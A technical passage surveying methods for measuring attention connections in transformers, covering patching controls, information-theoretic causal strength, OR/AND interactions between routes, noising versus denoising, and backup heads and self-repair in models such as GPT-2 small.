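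Original-name accuracy is a slightly weak control, because the model can get the right answer from the description alone. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, the edge cut lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%, as one would expect from a cut that removes information about names. Across all windows of layers, blocking the markers from the question, the text or the other options changed how often the model followed misplaced names by at most 5.9 points.

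### Using measures that fail in different ways

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, used two measures to find the layers in which a model moves information about a passage's language to the position where it answers. Each prompt contained a passage and a table assigning a symbol to each of four languages, and the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the vectors at the last few tokens with those from a prompt whose passage was in another language.

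The first measure estimated how highly the model would rank the other language's name, using an averaged linear map from that layer to the output. This map may be unreliable in early layers. The second measure checked whether the model gave the symbol for the other language in its own table. It doesn't depend on the map, but a broken model could give that symbol by chance. Both measures showed very little effect before layer 36 and a strong one at layer 39, so the early effect probably is weak and doesn't just look weak because of the map.

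Mazaheri corrected for guessing by subtracting the average rate of the two unrelated symbols from the rate of the predicted one. If the patch destroyed the computation and the model chose at random, each symbol would appear 25% of the time and the difference would be zero. Comparing with the unpatched model would make random answers look like an effect of about 25 percentage points. That comparison produced six high-confidence false positives in one of Mazaheri's runs.

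The four symbols' shares sum to one, so the rate of each unrelated symbol (last column) can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Layer patched | Excess of the predicted symbol | Accuracy | Each unrelated symbol, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 11 points | 81% | 3% |
| 39 | 37 points | 55% | 3% |
| 42 | 37 points | 53% | 3% |
| 45 | 23 points | 45% | 11% |
| 48–57 | 14–28 points | 17–21% | 17–23% |

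A successful patch lowers accuracy, because the predicted symbol is the wrong answer for the original passage. The share of unrelated symbols is therefore a better sign of damage. They stay rare up to layer 42, so the model is switching between the two relevant languages. From layer 48 on, many answers fit neither passage, which suggests that the patch is disrupting the computation.

The measures didn't always agree. At layer 39, patching the whole vector, the attention output or a single head changed the estimated ranking by nearly the same amount, but the effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. How much a patch changes what a vector appears to contain is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the answer.

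Zeroing and patching also fail in different ways, but a disagreement between them doesn't prove that the model was damaged. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching any one of several components can reverse a decision even when removing any one of them cannot. Suppose two connections each contribute 0.5 to a total logit difference of 1. Removing one leaves 0.5, so the answer stays the same. If patching instead changes that connection's contribution to −1, the difference becomes −0.5 and the answer changes.

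Patching can also succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an intervention could switch them on and produce the expected answer. Two common measures of how far the patched vector was from natural ones identified these cases poorly, and they did worse than chance on a task about "he" and "she".

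A better test was to limit the later neurons to the ranges of values they take in ordinary forward passes with the same answer, then measure how much of the effect remained. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, although the test would miss unusual combinations.

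### Holding out prompts and reporting intervals

An experimenter who tests hundreds of edges and reports the largest effects will overstate some of them. The remedy is to choose the edges on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Khan and colleagues ranked components on questions about company departments and topics, then tested them on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. The 19.4% in the table above comes from these held-out questions. Its 95% interval is 14.0 to 26.2%, from Wilson's formula for a proportion $\hat{p}$ among $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$:

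$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is 160 and $\hat{p}$ is 31/160.

They also wrote down 12 predictions before running the experiments, and nine were wrong. For example, they had expected the model to read the names in the first third of its layers, but it read them in layers 14 to 17. Without the written record, that result might have seemed obvious in hindsight.

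Patching experiments should also vary which prompts supply the replacement values. In a second task, Mazaheri tested 42 components with four pairings of the same prompts. The pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 were significant in all four. Most of the unstable results were small effects of single heads. The main effect, at layer 39, was more reliable. Mazaheri chose that layer using 20 examples. On 55 examples not used to select it, patching the layer raised the rate of the predicted symbol by 36 points, with a 95% interval of 24 to 49.

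The table matches each warning sign to its likely cause and a test to run next.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes with nothing cut | A bug | Patch each layer with its own activations and compare the logits with the standard code |
| Irrelevant edges have equally large scores | General damage | Match the controls by weight and by length of $A_j v_j$, or add a shuffled change of the same size |
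| Ordinary accuracy falls along with the outcome | The cut is too broad | Cut fewer heads or layers and repeat both measurements |
| The score is high under masking but near zero under zeroing | Extra weight on other sources, often from an empty sink | Check $A_j v_j$ and leave out the first token |
| The score is high under zeroing but zero under patching | Damage, constant content, or a source that is the same in both prompts | Change the source in the corrupted prompt, then try a value from an unrelated text |
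| The score is low under a cut but high under patching | Another route replaces the lost information | Cut both routes together |
| Unrelated wrong answers become common | The patch disrupts the computation | Patch earlier layers and subtract the rate of unrelated answers |
| The effect shrinks on new prompts or pairings | Selection of chance results | Fix the choice of edges and test it on a larger held-out set |

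## What the score says about the amount of information

A score can pass all of these checks and still be a poor guide to how much information a connection carries. If blocking attention from "Mary" to END lowers the logit difference by 2, that doesn't mean the connection carried 2 units of information, or that a connection with a score of 4 carries twice as much.

Information theory measures information in bits. Finding out which of $n$ equally likely possibilities is true provides $\log_2 n$ bits, so a choice between two names provides 1 bit and a choice among 100 names about 6.6. The amount of information in a sentence therefore depends on which other sentences were possible and how likely each one was, and the experimenter has to specify both before calculating it.

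Suppose the indirect object is "Mary" in half the prompts and "Alice" in the other half. Four quantities are then easy to confuse:

| Quantity | In the example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the source | Whether the vector at position 2 distinguishes "Mary" from "Alice" | A probe on that vector |
| Information sent along the edge | Whether what END reads there still distinguishes them | A probe on $A_j v_j$ |
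| Information the task uses | Whether the model's choice of name depends on that difference | Patching "Alice" in for "Mary" |
| Change in output | How far the logit difference moves when the edge is altered | The connectedness score |

A source can hold information that a head doesn't send, since each head in GPT-2 small reduces the source's 768 numbers to a value vector of 64 numbers. The destination can also receive information that the model doesn't use for the task. For example, in the networks that computed digits in other bases, probes could decode quantities at the source that had no effect on the answer through that connection.

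Intervening on a connection can change the output a lot even when the connection carries no information about the prompt. This can happen with attention sinks whose value is the same for every text.

### The strength of an arrow in bits

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, proposed a way to measure the effect of a cut in bits. They represent a system as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and treat each arrow as a wire. To measure the arrow from $X$ to $Y$, they cut the wire and feed the open end with random samples of $X$, in their usual proportions but independent of everything else. If $Z$ stands for the other direct causes of $Y$, the distribution after the cut is

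$$P_{\text{cut}}(x, y, z) = P(x, z) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', z)\, P(x')$$

The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence, also called relative entropy, between the normal joint distribution and this one:

$$C_{X \to Y} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{cut}}) = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x, y, z) \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x, z)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', z)\, P(x')}$$

$X$ keeps its value, and only what $Y$ receives from it changes. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that older people request more often but that protects them less. Cutting the arrow from a person's vaccination decision to infection means giving the same number of doses to people at random. The arrow's strength measures how much this changes the pattern of infections.

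They list five postulates for a measure of causal strength, and four are useful for thinking about attention:

- If $X$ is the only cause of $Y$ and nothing else connects them, the strength equals their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other.
- The strength depends only on how $Y$ responds to its direct causes and how often those causes occur together. It doesn't matter how $X$ got its value.
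- The strength is at least as large as the information $X$ provides about $Y$ once the other direct causes are known.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, every arrow in the set has zero strength.

The third postulate sets only a minimum because the information $X$ adds can be zero even when $Y$ depends on $X$. If $Z$ is always a copy of $X$, $X$ adds no information about $Y$ once $Z$ is known, even if $Y$ gets its value entirely from $X$. The same problem arises in a transformer when two positions hold the same name.

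### The XOR case

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent fair coin flips, and let $Y$ be their XOR. Whether $X$ is set to 0 or 1, $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average effect of $X$ on $Y$ and their mutual information are both zero. But once $Z$ is fixed, $X$ determines $Y$.

In normal operation, $P(y \mid x, z) = 1$ for the correct output. After the cut, $Y$ receives a random bit in place of $X$, so each output has a probability of 1/2. All four combinations of inputs contribute equally:

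$$C_{X \to Y} = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The arrow from $Z$ also has a strength of 1 bit, but the two arrows together have a strength of only 1 bit, so the strengths of separate arrows don't add up to the strength of the set. The strengths are the same if $Z$ is a copy of $X$ and $Y$ is always 0. Cutting either arrow would then make $Y$ equal 1 half the time, so each arrow affects $Y$ even though a constant output contains no information.

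A similar case in a language model would be a prompt that asks whether two statements agree. If the outcome is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", changing the first statement raises the outcome on some prompts and lowers it on others, and the average change may be zero. Defining the outcome as the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's avoids this cancellation.

Arrow strength is also not conserved across the network, so the same information can be counted more than once. If 12 variables each copy the same random bit, the arrows to them have a combined strength of 12 bits. In the example sentence, 12 positions come after "Mary", so adding up its connections could count the name 12 times.

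Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, explain that the 2013 measure also does not distinguish information a source produced from information it inherited. In their example, a late train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C. The arrow from B to C can be strong even if B added no delay of its own. Similarly, the score for a relay's connection to END counts in full a name that the relay got from "Mary". Janzing and colleagues therefore proposed a separate measure for what each variable adds.

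### What an estimate for a transformer would need

The definition doesn't fit a transformer neatly, because the vectors are continuous and earlier vectors determine each later one exactly, which makes the strength infinite. In the 2013 simulations, the estimates also became unreliable as the noise approached zero.

One way around this is to take the next token as $Y$, since the model gives probabilities for it. For $N$ prompts and $M$ donor prompts that supply replacement values, an estimate could be

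$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P_n \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P_{n \leftarrow m}\Big)$$

Here $P_n$ is the ordinary next-token distribution for prompt $n$, and $P_{n \leftarrow m}$ is the distribution when the destination reads the source's keys and values from donor $m$. This adapts the 2013 measure to use the next-token distribution instead of the vector that the edge directly feeds.

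The probabilities have to be averaged over donors before the divergence is computed. For the prompts with "Mary" and "Alice", suppose the model can answer only with one of these names and follows whichever one END reads. Half the donors have the same name as the prompt, and half have the other. The table compares a model that gives the right name a probability of 0.95 with one that gives it 0.9999.

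| Measure | Right name at 0.95 | Right name at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit difference | 2.94 | 9.21 |
| Average of the separate divergences | 1.91 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Divergence from the averaged probabilities | 0.71 bits | 1.00 bits |

The source distinguishes only two equally likely names, so it can provide at most 1 bit. The values in the last row stay within that limit, while the average fall in logit difference more than triples because the second model is more confident. Averaging the separate divergences gives up to 6.64 bits, well above the 1-bit limit.

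The score depends as much on the set of prompts as on the model. With 100 equally likely names, the same connection could have a strength of up to 6.6 bits. A strict version of the 2013 cut would use an independent donor for each arrow it removes. END might then read "Alice" in one layer and "Sarah" in the next, which could disrupt the model's computation. Ordinary patching avoids this by using one donor in all layers.

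The estimate also needs many donors. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for a related quantity, the average loss when random samples replace parts of the input. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the bound requires about 740 samples to be 95% sure that the error is at most 0.05. The same guarantee for all 91 connections in the "Mary" sentence at once requires about 1,640 samples per connection, or 149,000 forward passes for one prompt. These are worst-case figures for that loss, and estimating the divergence could take more or fewer samples.

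There appears to be no published estimate of this kind for attention between positions in a transformer. The closest applied example may be *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which measures how much information an agent's action provides about the next state of part of its environment. The paper proves that its measure is a single-situation version of the 2013 arrow strength.

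### Routes joined by OR and AND

When a second route hides a connection, the interaction effect shows how much the separate scores miss. Let $f(R)$ be the fall in the outcome after cutting a set of connections $R$. For connections $a$ and $b$, the interaction effect is

$$I(a, b) = f(\{a, b\}) - f(\{a\}) - f(\{b\})$$

Suppose the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Either route is enough for a right answer if the routes are joined by OR, but the model needs both if they are joined by AND. For comparison, the last row shows two routes that each contribute half of a numerical outcome.

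| Routes joined by | Cut $a$ | Cut $b$ | Cut both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The "star" experiment is close to the OR case, with an interaction effect of 65.0 percentage points between the direct route and the intermediate tokens.

For larger sets, the inclusion-exclusion formula separates the part of an effect that belongs to each combination $T$:

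$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |R|} f(R), \qquad f(\varnothing) = 0$$

If any one of three routes is enough to carry the information, cutting one or two of them scores zero. The whole effect is in the three-way term, so testing all pairs would miss it.

Even when strength is measured in bits, each arrow in a set can have a strength of zero while the set as a whole does not. Janzing and colleagues describe a decoder that receives several copies of a random bit and outputs the majority value. With three copies, the strength is 0 bits when one arrow into the decoder is cut, 0.42 bits when two are cut, and 1 bit when all three are cut.

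Averages can hide these patterns too. If two routes are joined by OR on half the prompts and by AND on the other half, the average scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, exactly as for addition. Aghilar and colleagues argue for replacing the single interaction number with three numbers for each source. They look at how much restoring the source helps, depending on which other sources are available:

- The unique part is the smallest gain in any of these contexts.
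- The redundant part is the gain when the source is the only one available, minus the smallest gain.
- The synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain when the source is the only one available.

These are 0, 1 and 0 in the OR case, and 0, 0 and 1 in the AND case. Calculating them for each prompt and then averaging gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the mixed set, compared with 0.5, 0 and 0 for addition. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) divides causal effects in a similar way, but acknowledges that the definition of redundancy is ambiguous.

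### How the softmax creates an OR

The kind of cut can affect which pattern appears, because masking moves a source's weight to other sources that may hold the same content. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0 to sources with values of 1, 1 and 0. Masking either of the first two sources leaves the output at 1, and masking both lowers it to 0. Zeroing either one lowers the output by 0.5, so the same connections follow the OR pattern under masking and the addition pattern under zeroing.

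Edin and colleagues call this "attention self-repair" and report that it occurred in every language model they tested. It also affects methods that use gradients to estimate scores cheaply. If $g_k$ is how fast the outcome $m$ rises with the weight on source $k$, the gradient for the attention score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \ne j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When all the sources with substantial weight are equally useful, the differences vanish and each source looks unimportant. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot at once, so stopping only one of them doesn't change the outcome. To correct for this, they flatten the attention weights when computing this gradient, which approximates changing several scores together.

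### Noising and denoising

Noising means patching corrupted content into a clean prompt, and denoising means patching clean content into a corrupted prompt. The earlier warning from Heimersheim and Nanda that the two tests aren't symmetric concerned the AND case. They show that the pattern reverses in the OR case, where noising one part changes nothing because the other is still clean, while denoising one part restores the answer.

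Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived the exact difference. Write $m$ with two subscripts, the first for the patched component and the second for the rest of the model, where $c$ means clean and $x$ means corrupted:

$$\text{noising} = m_{cc} - m_{xc}, \qquad \text{denoising} = m_{cx} - m_{xx}$$

$$\text{noising} - \text{denoising} = m_{cc} - m_{xc} - m_{cx} + m_{xx}$$

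They call this difference the interaction term. It measures how much more the component contributes when the rest of the model is clean.

| | $m_{cc}$ | $m_{xc}$ | $m_{cx}$ | $m_{xx}$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The signs are the opposite of those for two cuts. A redundant component contributes less when the other components are clean, but cutting it does more harm when its substitute has also been cut.

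The interaction term would be zero if the rest of the network only added the component's contribution to everything else. But the residual stream carries other information around any patched head, and later layers combine that information with the head's output nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the term, which shrinks as the two prompts' internal values become more similar.

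Their experiments fit this result. They ranked all the heads in several models by noising and by denoising, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect-object identification | The names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
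| Indirect-object identification | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect-object identification | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | Changes more of what the task depends on | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Choosing a later year | Changes more of what the task depends on | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the last task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Using similar prompts makes the two rankings agree, but it isn't better for every purpose. When the names are swapped, noising ranks none of GPT-2 small's four induction heads in the top 26, even though they help detect the repeated name. With three unrelated names, noising ranks one of these heads second.

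With the unrelated names, noising and denoising each missed different parts of the known mechanism. One name-mover head had the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but ranked 12th under noising, with an effect of only 0.294. Four backup heads that act like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

Denoising missed most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising put all nine of these duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising put only one there. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gives the later heads little useful information.

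Running both noising and denoising helps to tell OR from AND. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) labeled connections between components of GPT-2 small as OR if only denoising found them, AND if only noising did, and addition if both did. Removing one OR connection had little effect, while removing one AND connection had about the same effect as removing two. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function. The labels depend on where each search stops, so an addition connection can be mislabeled if only one search keeps it.

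Cutting more of the model can even do less harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when it wasn't. A single cut therefore can't measure a group's contribution in general, because that contribution depends on which other components are intact.

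### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair happens when researchers remove part of a model and other parts make up for some of the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured it in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), using GPT-2 small and sentences like the "Mary" example. Removing the three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

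To find backups, Gong and colleagues scored each head before and after removing the name movers and looked for the largest increases. This separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

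They also prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component test of the intact model. Their evidence for other mechanisms is much weaker. Across 12 further tests, the rank correlation between their score and the repair each head provided averaged only 0.12.

Heads that researchers classify as backups don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that act like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were gone, and another went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Testing each head once in the intact model would not reveal these differences.

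Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after damage. They argue that these components respond to the main signal all along, and usually oppose it, so removing the signal releases the opposition. They varied the signal with a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between the two possible answers, and −1 replaces it with the opposite signal. The contribution of a component $r$ then follows a straight line:

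$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A counterweight is a component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 tested components had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted results at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

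This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the components Ahmad and colleagues tested, although they note that another smooth curve could fit as well. They chose the 81 components for their effect on words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both kinds of response can occur together. In Pythia-410M, researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the text. As they did, the backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copying lost nearly all of their effect. Cutting only the direct path from the removed heads to selected backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so the loss of that direct input can't fully explain it.

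Either mechanism can make a score too low. If a connection adds 3 to the logit difference and causes a counterweight to subtract 1, cutting the connection removes both effects and lowers the difference by only 2. Dampening the connection in small steps could help tell the two mechanisms apart. With a linear counterweight, the drop in the logit difference would grow roughly in proportion to the dampening, while a backup that switches on would make the drop level off or partly reverse.

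### From heads to connections between positions

The formulas for interaction effects apply unchanged to connections between positions, because they only compare the outcomes of different forward passes. An experimenter can noise or denoise a connection by patching the keys and values that END reads at "Mary". A knockout has no denoising version because it uses no second prompt, but the interaction effect between two knockouts is still well defined.

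The rank correlations and the effects of particular heads don't apply to connections between positions in the same way. An attention edge depends on its destination's query as well as its source's key and value, so patching an edge may produce a different interaction term from patching a head's whole output. Chen and colleagues tested connections between heads and MLPs, so their OR and AND results are only an analogy for connections between positions. Attention self-repair applies directly, since it concerns how a destination divides its attention among sources.

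The backup heads are an imperfect match, because the backups that act like name movers also attend from END to "Mary". Blocking that connection in all 144 heads therefore blocks those backups too, so they can't mask its importance. They could mask it if the experimenter blocked only the three name movers.

At the level of positions, the equivalent of a backup is a relay or another position that holds the same information. One way to search for one, based on the method of Gong and colleagues, is to cut the connection of interest and score every other connection again with that cut in place. The increase in each connection's score equals the interaction effect between that connection and the one that was cut. In the "Mary" sentence, this takes 90 more forward passes for one chosen connection, or 4,095 to test every pair.
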